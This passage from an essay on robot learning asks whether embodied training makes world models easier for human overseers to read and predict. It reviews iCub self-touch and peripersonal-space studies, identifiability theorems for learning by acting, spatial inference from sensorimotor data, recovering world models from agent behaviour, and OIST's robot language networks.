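The labels in a learned body model can also mislead an overseer about the robot's actual body. *Incremental adaptation of a robot body schema based on touch events* (2018) calls the method highly effective but notes that it doesn't account for errors in the joint readings. When a sensor misreports an angle, the algorithm can compensate by changing something else, such as the length of the forearm. The model then predicts the contact point better, but its forearm length becomes less accurate. This is a realistic worry for the iCub because its cables are springy.

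A robot doesn't need a human shape to calibrate itself through self-touch. Hoffmann describes a later experiment on an industrial robot that could reach itself with a second arm. The experiment compared four sources of calibration data: self-contact, contact with a flat surface, cameras observing the robot, and an external measuring device. Self-contact gave the best and most stable results of any source used alone, and every combination of sources did better than any single one.

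### The space around the arm

In *Peripersonal Space and Margin of Safety around the Body*, Roncone, Hoffmann and colleagues (2016) had the iCub learn the probability that an approaching object would touch a particular patch of its skin. Some neurons in a monkey's brain similarly respond both to a touch on the arm and to an object approaching that part of the arm. The researchers took the robot's body model as given rather than having the robot learn it.

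Each patch, usually a group of ten sensors, had its own small table. The rows divided the object's distance into eight ranges, and the columns divided the time until it would arrive into four. Each of the 32 cells held two counts, one for approaches that ended in a touch on that patch and one for approaches that touched a different patch on the same body part. The estimated probability of contact at distance D and time T was then

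P(D, T) = touches / (touches + misses)

The robot first touched its own left forearm 82 times in 31 minutes, using its joint readings to track the approaching finger. It then repeated the touches 45 times, tracking the finger with its cameras. Next, an experimenter moved a cube and a small ball towards the robot, 53 times to the inner forearm, 34 times to the outer forearm and 77 times to the right palm. The researchers then tested what the robot had learned with a toy octopus it hadn't seen before. The arm moved away when the estimated probability of contact exceeded 40%, which happened on every approach in a session of about twenty minutes.

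The researchers could also read the robot's own errors from the tables. An object touching the skin should be at distance zero, but the robot's position estimates were often slightly off, so contact might occur at an apparent distance of two centimetres. The researchers fitted a line through each table and read off the distance at which the remaining time reached zero. The average error was 2.11 cm on the inner forearm, 1.73 cm on the outer forearm and 1.16 cm on the palm. The tables also compensated for these errors, because the robot had learned what distance it would perceive at actual contact.

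Omissions are also unusually easy to find in this model. In the first phase the finger touched only six of the eight patches the researchers had selected, and an overseer could see this immediately from the counts for the other two. A cell with no counts shows that the robot has no experience of that case, which is much more informative than a failed probe. However, the researchers smoothed the tables to fill the gaps, and after a single touch the smoothed tables gave a probability of contact close to 1 in some regions. An overseer would need the raw counts to tell which predictions were based on experience. The model also leaves out anything without a row or column, such as the object's temperature or sharpness.

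All this follows from storing experience as labelled counts. The body did affect the values in the tables, in ways an overseer could partly predict. Two neighbouring patches on the forearm went through the same approaches, but the one nearer the wrist was touched less often and ended up with lower probabilities. Someone who knew a patch's position and training could have guessed this. The result is a modest example of the first premise, and the history of touches mattered as much as the arm itself.

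You couldn't tell what the robot was going to do from the tables alone, even if you read them completely. The researchers turned avoidance into reaching by reversing the direction of the movement, so that the patch most likely to be touched moved towards the object. Two robots could therefore have identical models of the space around them, and one would avoid a hand while the other reached for it.

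### Neural networks on the same robot

Not all of the models the iCub learned through its body were readable. Nguyen, Hoffmann and colleagues had the robot make exploratory movements and trained a deep neural network on the results. From the two camera images and the position of the head and eyes, the network calculated the arm joint angles needed to reach an object and which part of the body would touch it. The robot had the same kind of body as in the self-touch experiments and learned from its own movements, but the entire relation between sight and reach was stored in the network's weights, and there was no longer a number for the length of the forearm.

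In *Body models in humans, animals, and robots*, Hoffmann (2020) uses this network as an example of the move towards implicit models, and warns that such models are less interpretable, which is a drawback when safety is at stake. This is his expert judgement, since he doesn't report probing the network. Researchers might well be able to recover the hand's position from it, but they would have to look for it, as in any other deep network.

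Straka and Hoffmann made a similar change to the model of nearby space. Their 2017 version replaced the tables with a neural network. One part of the network learned by itself to represent an object's position and velocity, and another learned to predict where the object would touch. The network also accounted for uncertainty in all the variables. The task stayed much the same, but the internal states became harder to interpret because an overseer could no longer look up an estimate in a labelled cell. They trained this version in simulation, so it isn't a clean comparison with the robot's tables.

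Some networks make up for this by producing outputs that people can read. In *Multimodal representation models for prediction and control from partial information*, Zambelli, Cully and Demiris (2019) trained a variational autoencoder on data from the iCub's senses. This kind of network compresses its input into a probability distribution over a set of latent variables, then reconstructs the input from those variables. The trained network could reconstruct missing data from one sense using the others, predict the robot's own sensorimotor state and the visible movements of other agents, and control the robot to imitate a movement it had seen.

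An overseer could withhold one sense from such a network and see what it fills in, which would reveal some of what it has learned about how the senses go together. But the researchers trained it to produce these reconstructions, and Li and colleagues' criterion excludes anything the task already requires as an output. Under that criterion, finding the missing sense inside the network wouldn't count as discovering a world model. The reconstructions are in familiar units, but the latent variables that produce them are unlabeled. The network also represents that different arm postures can put the hand in the same place, so a single reconstructed posture could hide others that it treats as equally good.

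*Active inference body perception and action for humanoid robots* (Oliver, Lanillos and Cheng, 2019) describes a different sort of model for the iCub, which estimates the state of the robot's body and predicts what the robot should sense. When the prediction is wrong, the robot can revise the estimate or move so that the prediction comes true. The robot adapted to visual changes, noisy sensors and differences between its model and its real body. The model also predicted that the robot would make involuntary movements when its senses conflicted. Such a movement might look like a motor fault, but an overseer who could compare the robot's estimate of its body with its sensor readings would have a good chance of explaining it. Here too, the explanation would be possible because the researchers built the model around an estimate and a prediction error.

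### Explicit and distributed body models

In his review, Hoffmann places robots and animals along several scales, and the most relevant one for an overseer runs from explicit to implicit. The iCub's standard body model is near the explicit end. Each number in it corresponds to a particular part of the robot, and all the software that needs the model uses a single shared copy. Hoffmann attributes the model's interpretability to these engineering choices. They also make the model easier to maintain and help it work in postures the robot has never tried, because the geometry of rigid links is the same in every posture.

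To reach for something, an octopus points the base of an arm towards the target and sends a bend travelling along the arm until the suckers touch. In a computer model of the arm, two numbers, the strength of the muscle signal and its travel time, were enough to specify the extension, and two more set its direction. The octopus may never need to represent how long its arm is. Researchers who stimulated the movement centres of its brain found no orderly map of the body there.

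Primates are somewhere in between. Their brains contain many partial models of the body, which overlap and often serve particular tasks. Neuroscientists have recorded from the motor cortex for decades, but they still disagree about whether its cells specify muscle force, the direction of movement or the goal of the action. This is a problem for the third premise of the hypothesis, that human-like content is easier to decode, because human brains presumably have human-like content and are still hard to read. This is partly because researchers can't record every neuron in a brain, as they can every unit in an artificial network. But they also disagree about what the recorded cells mean, and better access wouldn't necessarily settle that.

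Hoffmann doesn't recommend that robots keep explicit models in every case. A robot that relies on a single model is fragile, because an error in the model affects everything that uses it. Animals cope better with injury, since they often have another way to do the same task. He expects robots to become more robust but less interpretable if they adopt some of this redundancy. If he is right, making a robot's mind more like an animal's would tend to make it harder to inspect, which is nearly the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts.

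The explicit models needn't be hand-written, however. The review describes a four-legged robot, built by Bongard, Zykov and Lipson, that worked out how its own limbs were arranged. It searched for the simulated body whose predicted sensor readings best matched its own readings after each action. Another robot, a single arm, used a camera to observe itself and learned a network of probabilities describing which parts moved with which joints. Both learned more of their own structure than the iCub did in the self-touch experiment. Neither had a human shape, but their models were readable because the researchers had them learn in terms of limbs and joints.

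### What the experiments compared

Testing whether the body is responsible for what a learner represents requires changing the body and keeping everything else the same. One experiment in Hoffmann's review does this, although not with the iCub. Mori and Kuniyoshi simulated a human fetus and varied the distribution of touch sensors on its skin. The simulated fetus developed kicking and jerking movements like those of a real fetus when the sensors were concentrated in the same places as in a real one, but developed neither when they were spread evenly. A fairly small change to the body therefore altered what the system learned to do, which is good evidence that bodies matter. The reported result is about movements, though, and doesn't show whether the internal states became easier to predict or read. Hoffmann describes the iCub's skin as having a uniform density of sensors, so in this respect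 the iCub resembles the less human version of the simulated fetus.

The iCub's researchers compared the robot with toddlers, one posture with another, and a finger tracked through the joints with one tracked by camera. They didn't compare a learner with a body to a learner without one, or measure how easily an outsider could read each one's model. So the experiments can't establish that the body made the readable models readable. The reaching network and the four-legged robot suggest that readability depends more on the form in which a model stores what it learns than on the body, but they differ from the other systems in too many ways to prove it.

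The study of nearby space includes a rough comparison between learning by moving and learning while still. The robot learned one table for a patch of its forearm by touching it with its own finger, and another for the same patch by holding its arm still while a person brought objects towards it. The two tables were similar, but the one from self-touch was sharper. Roncone and colleagues attribute the difference to camera noise and the person's less regular movements. If they are right, a robot that kept still could have learned nearly the same model, provided that someone moved the objects precisely enough and the robot could track them as accurately as its own finger.

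## Does acting on the world fix what a learner represents?

The iCub learned first by touching itself and then by keeping still, but the two conditions differed in more than the action. A proof can compare learning with and without action while keeping everything else the same. Several theorems concern what a learner can work out by watching, and how much more it can work out if its data include actions and their effects. They are the strongest theoretical support for the first premise of the hypothesis, that a learner's body and environment largely fix what its world model represents.

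The theorems are about identifiability. Underlying variables, such as the positions of a hand and a cup, are identifiable if the available data determine them up to harmless changes, such as which position is stored first or whether it is in inches or centimeters. Every learner that fits the data perfectly must then learn the same variables, so an overseer could predict them before looking inside. Otherwise, two learners can fit the data equally well but represent the world with different variables.

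### Two codes for a hand and a cup

Imagine a camera pointed at a hand and a cup, each of which slides along its own rail. Let h and c be their positions, and suppose that these are independent standard Gaussian variables. Each follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and neither carries any information about the other. A network might store the pair (h, c), the separate code. It might instead store a mixed code:

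((h + c)/√2, (h − c)/√2)

The two numbers in the mixed code are also independent standard Gaussians. They preserve all the information in h and c, since their sum divided by √2 is h and their difference divided by √2 is c. Any set of still images that fits one code therefore fits the other equally well. A person can interpret the mixed code too, because its first number is proportional to the midpoint between the hand and the cup, and its second to the gap between them, which may be more useful for grasping than either position.

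The trick is easy with Gaussians, but *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proves something similar for any two or more independent variables that have a probability density. Infinitely many reversible transformations leave the distribution of the variables unchanged but mix them so completely that changing any original variable changes all the new ones. A method given only the images can't determine which set of variables produced them. The theorem applies to methods with no built-in assumptions, and the paper acknowledges that real data may have structure that suitable assumptions could exploit.

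In practice, the assumptions people had tried weren't enough to reliably separate the underlying variables. Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models on seven sets of images, using six methods designed to separate them. The random starting point and the tuning affected the separation more than the choice of method did, and the researchers found no way to identify the well-separated models without access to the true variables. An overseer who knew the data and the method would still have had trouble predicting what each number in a given model's representation stood for.

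### What watching over time adds

A film is more informative than a pile of stills. Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, analyse a method that trains a network on pairs of related views, such as neighbouring frames. The training pulls the representations of the two views together. It also keeps the representations as a whole spread out in a standard Gaussian, so that the network can't succeed by treating every image alike. The proof assumes that each underlying variable z changes between views according to

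z′ = ρz + √(1 − ρ²) η

where η is fresh Gaussian noise and ρ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how similar the views are. In that world, the best possible representation is a rotation or reflection of the true variables, because any nonlinear distortion would make the two views less alike. With ρ = 0.9, a number that depends linearly on z has a correlation of 0.9 between views, but a purely quadratic one has a correlation of only 0.81, and a cubic one 0.73.

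This theorem rules out infinitely many other codes, but it doesn't distinguish the mixed code from the separate code, because one is a reflection of the other. Its guarantee also depends on the bell curves, since no other distribution supports it in worlds with independent variables, additive noise and statistics that don't change over time. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) adds that such guarantees don't specify the causal variables or intervention targets that a system needs to act.

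The remaining ambiguity is mild for an overseer who can train a linear probe on recordings of the hand's true position, because the probe can undo a rotation or reflection. It is more of a nuisance for someone who opens the network without knowing what to look for, because neither number in the mixed code tracks the hand on its own. Still, in this idealised world a learner that has never moved anything already has an inspectable state, and real networks learn some physics from passive video, so a body has to add something beyond what passive learning provides.

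### What actions add

Still images can't show what an action does. *Symmetry-Based Disentangled Representation Learning requires Interaction with Environments* (Caselles-Dupré, Garcia-Ortiz and Filliat, 2019) gives the example of an agent that changes colour when it acts. The colours might run red, green, blue and back to red, or red, blue, green and back to red, and an unordered set of pictures would look the same either way. The paper proves this for symmetries, which are reversible changes, such as moving or turning, that leave some aspects of the world unchanged. To learn how a symmetry works, a learner needs transitions, each consisting of an observation, an action and the next observation. The proof doesn't cover irreversible actions like eating something.

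The test world was a disc on a square that wraps around, so a disc that leaves at the top comes back at the bottom. A standard method found the disc's two coordinates from still images, but a second network had to learn from transitions how the four possible moves would change them. The researchers then required every move to act linearly on the representation, and proved that this takes four numbers instead of two. Each direction wraps around like a clock face, and the position of a clock hand needs two coordinates for turning it to be linear. When the researchers gave the standard method four numbers, it ignored two. A network trained on transitions learned the four-number version. Actions therefore helped change the form of the representation, although the researchers imposed the requirement of linearity.

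Suppose the learner in the earlier example can move the hand. An action that shifts h by 1 and leaves the cup alone changes the separate code by (1, 0) and the mixed code by (0.71, 0.71). If learning favors sparse changes, in which each action alters as few numbers as possible, the learner will end up with the separate code. This argument is the core of the theoretical case for learning by acting.

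However, the case depends on that preference. In *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) study networks that predict the next representation from the current one and the action. They assume that the observations reveal the full state and that Gaussian variables respond linearly to actions. They prove that even then, training recovers the variables and the effects of actions only up to a rotation or reflection, because every rotated or reflected version has exactly the same loss. For example, a network with the mixed code reaches that loss by learning that the action adds (0.71, 0.71).

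Even this weaker result requires that actions vary when the state doesn't. If a robot always pushes a cup when it is close and never when it is far away, its data can't separate the effect of pushing from the effect of closeness. The network may predict the robot's usual behaviour well but be badly wrong about what would happen if the robot did something else. A skilled robot with fixed habits might therefore provide worse training data than a clumsy one. The variables also have to be about equally predictable. If 90% of the variation in the hand's next position is predictable but only 50% of the cup's, the guarantee no longer holds, because some nonlinear function of the hand's position could be up to 81% predictable, and the network could learn that function instead of the cup's position.

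Researchers in causal representation learning, the field that tries to recover causal variables from raw observations, have found assumptions that do settle the choice. *BISCUIT* (Lippe, Magliacane and colleagues, 2023) assumes that at each moment an action either affects a variable or leaves it alone. The learner sees the action, such as the position of a robot's arm, but is not told which variables it affects. For example, four actions might move the hand by 1, the cup by 1, both, or neither. In the separate code, each number has two possible average changes, 0 and 1. In the mixed code, each has three: 0, 0.71 and 1.41 for the first number, and −0.71, 0 and 0.71 for the second. A yes-or-no switch for each number has only two settings, so it can describe the separate code but not the mixed one.

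The theorem itself needs more than this count:

- Different states must produce different images, and no hidden factor may influence the variables.
- The variables at one moment must be independent of each other, given the previous moment and the action.
- The learned model must fit the data perfectly.
- Each variable must have its own pattern of interactions, so that no two always respond together.
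- The action's effect must either change the shape of each variable's distribution, for instance its spread, or depend on the previous state in a different way for each variable.

Under these conditions the learner recovers every variable, though the variables may come out in a different order and each may be stretched differently. If the interactions don't depend on the previous state, ⌊log₂ K⌋ + 2 different actions can be enough for K variables, or five for nine variables.

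Lippe and colleagues also tested the method in a simulated kitchen with 18 variables, including the position of a plate and whether the microwave was on. On a score where 1 means each learned variable perfectly matches a true one, the method reached 0.96, compared with 0.48 to 0.63 for three earlier methods. But the learner had nothing like a humanoid body. A program picked valid actions at random, and the learner received each one only as a point in the image, like a click on the object.

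*I Act Therefore I Am* (Liu, Huang and Shi, 2026) proves a similar result without yes-or-no switches. For d underlying variables, the theorem requires 2d + 1 actions with sufficiently diverse effects, independent noise, and observations that depend smoothly and invertibly on the state. Diversity is defined using the first and second derivatives of each variable's log-probability. For a Gaussian variable, the second derivative is −1/σ², where σ² is the variance of the noise, so it changes only if the action changes that variance. An action that moves the hand by 1 with the usual noise therefore fails the diversity condition, so the theorem doesn't contradict the one by Zhang and colleagues.

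In *I Act Therefore I Am*, an existing model's representation contained nearly all the information about the state of a simulated control task, but mixed the variables together. A nonlinear decoder recovered the state with an R² of 0.989, but when the researchers matched each number in the representation to a true variable, the average correlation was only 0.485. An overseer reading the numbers one by one would have been misled. The method that Liu and colleagues propose separated the variables better on all four tasks they tried. On synthetic data, the average correlation rose from 0.86 with five distinct actions to 0.96 with fifty. It fell to 0.53 when they hid some of the observations, which is a concern for robots because objects may be hidden from their view.

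### When motors and concepts don't match

The same reasoning can lead a learner away from the overseer's concepts. For example, outside forces might bend two finger joints separately, so that their angles in passive data are again independent standard Gaussians, while a single motor bends both joints together, as in the iCub's ring and little fingers. A command that moves each joint by 1 changes the separate code by (1, 1) and the mixed code by (1.41, 0). A preference for sparse changes now selects the mixed code, whose first number measures how far the finger has curled and whose second measures how much more one joint has bent than the other.

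Outside pushes could favor the separate code again if the learner counted them as actions too. A push on one joint changes one number in the separate code and two in the mixed code, while a motor command changes two in the separate code and one in the mixed code. If a fraction p of these actions are motor commands, each action changes an average of 1 + p numbers in the separate code and 2 − p in the mixed code. Fewer numbers therefore change in the mixed code, on average, when more than half of the actions are motor commands.

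The learner's variables depend on its motors and its history, and may not match the concepts an overseer has in mind. Curl is easy enough to understand, but an engineer who wants to know whether one joint has jammed would find that joint's angle spread over two numbers. A linear probe could still recover the angle if the network had kept both numbers, but a network with no use for the second might have dropped it.

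The *BISCUIT* theorem excludes the coupled finger, because its two joints always respond to the motor together. A similar problem arose in one of the paper's experiments, where a simulated robot with three fingers handled a cube. Touching the cube affects its position, rotation and velocity at once, so the researchers scored these as a single variable. A person would see three separate variables, and someone worried about the robot throwing the cube would care most about velocity. In the kitchen, the method had trouble separating the egg from the plate. The researchers think this is probably because the agent can pick up only one of them at a time and the two can't be in the same place.

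This is encouraging for prediction, because an overseer who knew how the motors were connected could have foreseen the curl variable. It also gives some theoretical support to the second premise, since a robot with human-like motor couplings should tend to learn more human-like variables. But people also get concepts from language and science, so they can understand what a joint angle is without having a separate muscle for each finger joint.

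Some of what a network learns by acting may not depend much on a particular body. Liu and colleagues trained a network on recordings of three kinds of robot arm and tested it on two kinds that were not in its training data. It predicted their movements 20 steps ahead with an R² above 0.90. The score measures how closely the network's predictions match its own later representations, so it doesn't establish what those representations stand for. Still, the result suggests that an overseer shouldn't attribute everything in a robot's model to the shape of its arm.

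### Working out the dimension of space

In *Is There Something Out There?* (2003), Philipona, O'Regan and Nadal considered a learner that knows nothing about its own body. It sends motor commands and receives signals, but it doesn't know that some of the signals come from eyes or that there is a world outside. They showed that the learner could still work out how many dimensions space has.

The method relies on compensation. If an object moves a metre away, it looks smaller, and the learner can restore the original view by walking forward a metre. Changes that its own movement can undo in this way reveal the structure of space. The Neurorobotics Project's *Inferring Space from Sensorimotor Dependencies*, which documents a later implementation, lays out the steps. The learner first discards signals that never change when only the environment does, because these report its own posture. It then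 counts the independent ways in which the remaining signals can vary when only the body moves (p), when only the environment changes (e), and when both do (b). The number of independent compensated movements is

d = p + e − b

because variations that either the body or the environment can produce appear in both p and e, but only once in b.

In a companion paper, *Perception of the structure of the physical world*, Philipona, O'Regan and colleagues applied the idea to a simulated rat's head with two eyes, two ears and eight whiskers, surrounded by nine lights. They scrambled its commands and sensations into 300 channels each. The algorithm found 14 dimensions of variation from moving the body, 27 from moving the lights (nine lights in three dimensions), and 35 from moving both. The overlap is 14 + 27 − 35 = 6 dimensions, which is correct because a rigid object in three-dimensional space can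 shift in three independent directions and turn about three axes.

The learner would find the same number of dimensions with quite different sensors, as long as they provided the same information. This part of its world model is therefore very predictable, but because of the structure of the world rather than the particular body. Still, the body's sensors must register every change in the environment, their signals must depend smoothly on the body's movements, and the learner must be able to keep still while the environment moves. A learner whose head could turn but not travel would have found fewer than six dimensions.

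The rat's body influenced how many controls the algorithm found. The simulation gave the head 16, but the algorithm found only 14, because each eye's pupil and eyelids have the same effect on how much light gets in. An engineer would list the pupil and eyelids separately, but the algorithm treated them as one control. It also found commands that moved the head rigidly, but it couldn't yet separate shifts from turns, so its basic movements were arbitrary mixtures of the two. The algorithm was designed for this purpose, so its results prove that the information is available to a learner that can act, but not that a trained network would store it in a recognisable form.

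*Space as an invention of biological organisms* goes further and argues that a notion of space could emerge simply as a compact summary of the sensory changes an organism can cancel by moving, whether or not physical space exists.

### Recovering a world model from behaviour

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that the behaviour of a sufficiently general agent contains enough information to reconstruct how its environment works. They define a world model as the environment's transition probabilities, the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′. Li and colleagues' criterion leaves out this part of a world model.

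The overseer only needs to give the agent either-or goals and watch which alternative it pursues, without looking inside it. Suppose the overseer wants to know how often a certain push sends a cup to the edge of the table. The overseer asks the agent to try the push 100 times and achieve one of two results: the cup reaches the edge at most k times, or more than k times. Each alternative starts with a different action, so the agent's first move reveals its choice. A competent agent picks the likelier result, which is "more than k" when k is small and "at most k" when k is large. If it switches at around k = 30, the probability is about 0.3. Repeating this for every state, action and outcome yields the whole model.

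The error in each recovered probability P̂ satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

where n is the largest number of sub-goals the agent can handle in sequence, and δ is its failure rate relative to the best possible agent. For n = 101, δ = 0.1 and a true probability of 0.3, the error is at most about 0.07. For a true probability of 0.01, the limit is about 0.015, so the recovered model could miss the event altogether. This would be a serious omission if the event were a cup of hot tea tipping over.

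The proof assumes a finite environment with fixed rules, in which the agent can get from any state to any other. It also assumes that the agent sees the full state, which robots rarely do, although *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of it. In a test with 20 states and five actions, the average error shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n, even though the agents failed completely at some goals. But nobody can recover anything useful from an agent that pursues only immediate outcomes, even if it does so perfectly. Similarly, the soft gripper that closes on any dark patch can do its job well without a model to inspect.

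Richens and colleagues think this helps safety, because the recoverable model becomes more accurate as the agent becomes more capable. The procedure would also work on a system whose weights are private. But the overseer has to supply the list of states, so the procedure can't uncover a concept the overseer hasn't thought of. Even the small test environment has 2,000 possible combinations of state, action and next state. The recovered model also describes the actual environment, and doesn't show how the agent represents that environment or whether the agent uses the model to plan. Recovering the agent's own picture of the world, including its mistakes, requires assuming that the agent acts almost optimally according to that picture.

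The proof doesn't require a physical body. It defines an agent as any rule that turns a history and a goal into an action. The theorem could apply to software that manages a warehouse's stock towards many different long-term goals, but not to a robot arm that repeats one movement. It supports the idea that competence at varied, extended tasks makes some of the content of an agent's world model predictable, but not that having a body makes it more so.

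### Acting and watching

In a classic 1963 experiment, the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein separated the effects of acting from those of watching. They raised kittens in the dark and then placed them in pairs in a lit carousel. One kitten could walk, and a mechanism carried the other through matching movements, so both saw much the same things. Later, the kittens that had walked reached out their paws as they approached a surface and avoided an apparent drop. The kittens that had been carried did so only after some time moving around freely.

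The pairing is a good model for experiments on machines because both kittens see the same things but only one produces the movement. It didn't isolate that difference perfectly, though. The passive kitten could move its legs without affecting what it saw, which might have taught it to ignore the connection between movement and sight, and it may also have paid less attention.

Researchers could let one network control a robot arm and train an identical network on the recorded camera images. They could also give a third network both the images and the recorded motor commands, which was impossible with kittens. The theorems on transitions predict that this third network could do as well as the one that acted, because the theorems depend on what the data contain and not on who chose the actions. Caselles-Dupré and colleagues use "interaction" to mean only that the training data consist of transitions.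 If the prediction is right, a good log of someone else's movements could replace acting, and the acting network would keep an advantage only if it chose more informative actions, such as pushing the cup in situations where the recorded robot never had.

A difference between the network that acts and the one that only watches would not show that the shape of the body matters. To test that, researchers would have to change the body. For instance, they could give the two coupled finger joints separate motors and check whether the network replaces its single variable for curl with two joint angles.

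## Are the networks inside robots easier to read?

The most direct public claim that embodiment makes networks more transparent comes from the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology (OIST). Its 2025 press release contrasts a small network, trained on a robot arm's movements, with large language models, which have become more opaque as they have grown. Researchers can see a lot of what OIST's network is doing, but that could be because it is far smaller than a language model, has a different design or had much less to learn.

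Much larger networks now control robots, and researchers have begun to examine them with tools developed for language models. Most of these networks contain a pretrained language model. If learning through a body made networks of any size easier to read, these robot networks should be noticeably easier to read than the language models inside them.

### Forty instructions for a robot arm

*Development of Compositionality and Generalization through Interactive Learning of Language and Action* (Vijayaraghavan, Queißer and colleagues, 2024), a preprint of the study that OIST publicised, describes a network trained on recordings of a robot arm handling coloured blocks. Each recording combined low-resolution video, the arm's joint angles and a sentence such as "put green on blue". The eight actions were grasping a block, moving it in one of four directions, and stacking it on a green, blue or yellow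 block. With five block colours, this gave 40 combinations, each recorded ten times.

The network has separate branches for vision, joint angles and language. They are recurrent, which means that each step of the calculation uses information retained from earlier steps. The first two branches predict what the camera will see and how the joints will move, and an associative network on top connects them. The language branch produces the sentence from a list of just ten numbers, called the parametric bias. At every moment of a movement, the associative network has to predict the same ten numbers, and training penalises the difference:

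L = k Σₜ ‖P̃ₜ − P‖²

where P is the list for the sentence, P̃ₜ is the associative network's prediction at time t, and k, which is 100, sets how much the penalty counts. The penalty is smallest when the prediction stays constant throughout the movement. The ten numbers therefore come to represent the task as a whole and not the arm's position at a particular moment.

To plan a movement, the network keeps its weights fixed and searches for latent variables that would produce the requested sentence. These variables also generate a video of the expected movement and the matching joint angles. The researchers compared these predicted movements with recordings but didn't run them on the physical arm.

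They trained the network on about 80%, 60% or 40% of the combinations and tested it on the rest, then did the same with smaller sets of 30, 15 and 9 combinations. The table gives the results for the largest and smallest sets. "Familiar" means the network had trained on the instruction but not on those block positions.

| Combinations in training | Error, familiar instruction | Error, new combination | Correct sentence for a new combination |
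|---|---|---|---|
| 32 of 40 | 0.031 | 0.036 | 71% |
| 16 of 40 | 0.034 | 0.071 | 52% |
| 7 of 9 | 0.034 | 0.066 | 59% |
| 3 of 9 | 0.041 | 0.123 | 41% |

The last column comes from the reverse task, in which the network observed a movement and had to name it. Variety in training clearly helped, since the network trained on 32 combinations did almost as well on new ones as on familiar ones, while the network trained on three did not.

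The average errors understate how serious the failures were. In most failed cases, the network chose the wrong colour or action and then generated a smooth movement. A video of the arm stacking the wrong block differs from the correct video in fairly few pixels. An overseer would learn more from watching the video than from the error score.

### A map of ten numbers

The researchers also reduced the ten numbers to two and plotted them. They used a form of principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. In the plot for the network trained on 32 combinations, the stacking tasks were on the left, the moving tasks on the right, and grasping in between. The four moves appeared in the order right, back, front, left, and this order was largely the same for every colour. Combinations the network hadn't trained on also fit the pattern.

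The two dimensions accounted for more than 90% of the variance, so the flat map leaves out little of the variation in the ten numbers. But this doesn't show that the map is meaningful, because the figure was also above 90% for the networks trained on the two smallest sets, whose maps were inconsistent from one colour to the next. The map also covers only the parametric bias, which has to stay the same wherever the blocks are, so someone who wanted to know whether the arm was about to knock over the purple block would have to look elsewhere in the network.

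The arm may have contributed less to the map than Vijayaraghavan and colleagues think. They conclude that learning from movement influenced the map significantly, because tasks with similar movements ended up close together. But those tasks also have similar sentences. Every stacking sentence contains "put" and "on", and every moving sentence contains "move". A network trained on the sentences alone might well form the same groups, and might repeat the pattern for each colour because the colour words are interchangeable.

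The order of the four moves is better evidence, since nothing in the sentences puts "right" closer to "back" than to "left". If the same order appeared in networks trained from different random starts, it would be hard to explain without the movements. The researchers trained each network from five starts but show only one map per group. The preprint also doesn't include a network trained only on language, so it can't separate the influence of the arm from that of the sentences.

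The ablations, in which the researchers removed parts of the network and retrained it, also don't show whether having a body made the map easier to read. Every version kept the joint angles, and the researchers didn't report whether removing anything made the map harder to read. Removing visual attention and two visual memories raised the error in the predicted images for new combinations from 0.025 to 0.096, and the error in the joint angles from 0.012 to 0.024, so these parts evidently help the network to predict.

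An outsider can see some of what this network does by looking at its visual memories. When the arm moves a block, the block disappears from the first memory and appears in the second. The network learned this division of labour in training, but people can see it because the researchers built both memories to hold pictures. They also forced everything the language branch needed through ten numbers, so there was a small map to draw. OIST credits the shallow architecture for the visible latent state, but these design choices probably helped at least as much.

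Whether the network learned through a body at all is also debatable. OIST describes its training as "embodied interactions", but a programmed controller chose the arm's movements, and the network learned from the recordings. Pezzulo and colleagues' definition of a grounded world model requires continuous and open-ended interaction, so this one wouldn't qualify. Theorems about learning from transitions suggest that good recordings can be enough, so training on them needn't have limited what the network learned. But because the network didn't choose the movements, the study can't show that acting made it more transparent.

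The release also makes the safety claim that a word like "suffering" would carry more emotional weight for a network that learned it through embodied experience. The network studied had a 20-word vocabulary for moving blocks around and no sense resembling pain.

### Robots that explored for themselves

A later OIST project, described in the 2025 preprint *Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration*, comes closer to learning by acting. According to OIST's press release, *Curious robots mimic how children can learn to understand language*, the researchers trained a simulated robot with wheels, an arm, a camera and a sense of touch. It used the same family of recurrent network as the block-stacking arm, but learned by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and receives rewards. The robot received one reward for carrying out a spoken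 command and another, which served as curiosity, for actions that forced its network to revise its internal beliefs.

Robots with the curiosity reward learned the commands in half the time. Halfway through training they were also knocking objects over, although no task required it. As in the earlier study, more varied training improved performance on unfamiliar commands. The robots succeeded on 25% of them after training with 48 combinations, and on 85% after training with 180.

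OIST calls these networks "transparent by design" because researchers have free access to the hidden state that encodes the robot's predictions, and can follow its plans as it works. That access is a good reason to use the networks for studying development, but it is weaker evidence that people can read them, since access to every variable in the iCub wasn't enough to explain its reaching network. The release doesn't report a test of how accurately a person could read a plan from the hidden state, or whether curiosity made this easier. The comparison between curious and incurious robots would have been a good opportunity to test the effect of curiosity, because the robots shared a body and a network design but differed in how they explored.

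One experiment in the project suggests that a robot's body alone reveals little about how it will behave. The researchers swapped the meanings of two commands, so that "watch magenta pillar" earned a reward for going near the green pole, and vice versa. The robots learned the exception, lost it for a while as they picked up the general pattern, and then learned it again. An overseer could have predicted the final behaviour from the training rewards, but not from the wheels, the arm or the camera.

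### Concepts older than the robot

Vision-language-action models usually begin as vision-language models trained on images and text from the internet. Engineers then train them to imitate recordings of robots at work. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) asked how this robot training affects the concepts the models had already learned.

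Their method relies on a convenient fact about feed-forward layers, one of the main components of these networks. Such a layer's output is a weighted sum,

FFN(x) = Σᵢ fᵢ(x) wᵢ

where fᵢ(x) is the activity of neuron i on input x, and wᵢ is a fixed vector belonging to that neuron. The vectors are in the same space as the network's final output, so researchers can calculate which words each vector makes more likely. If "mouse", "keyboard" and "keys" are near the top of the list, the neuron probably has something to do with computer equipment.

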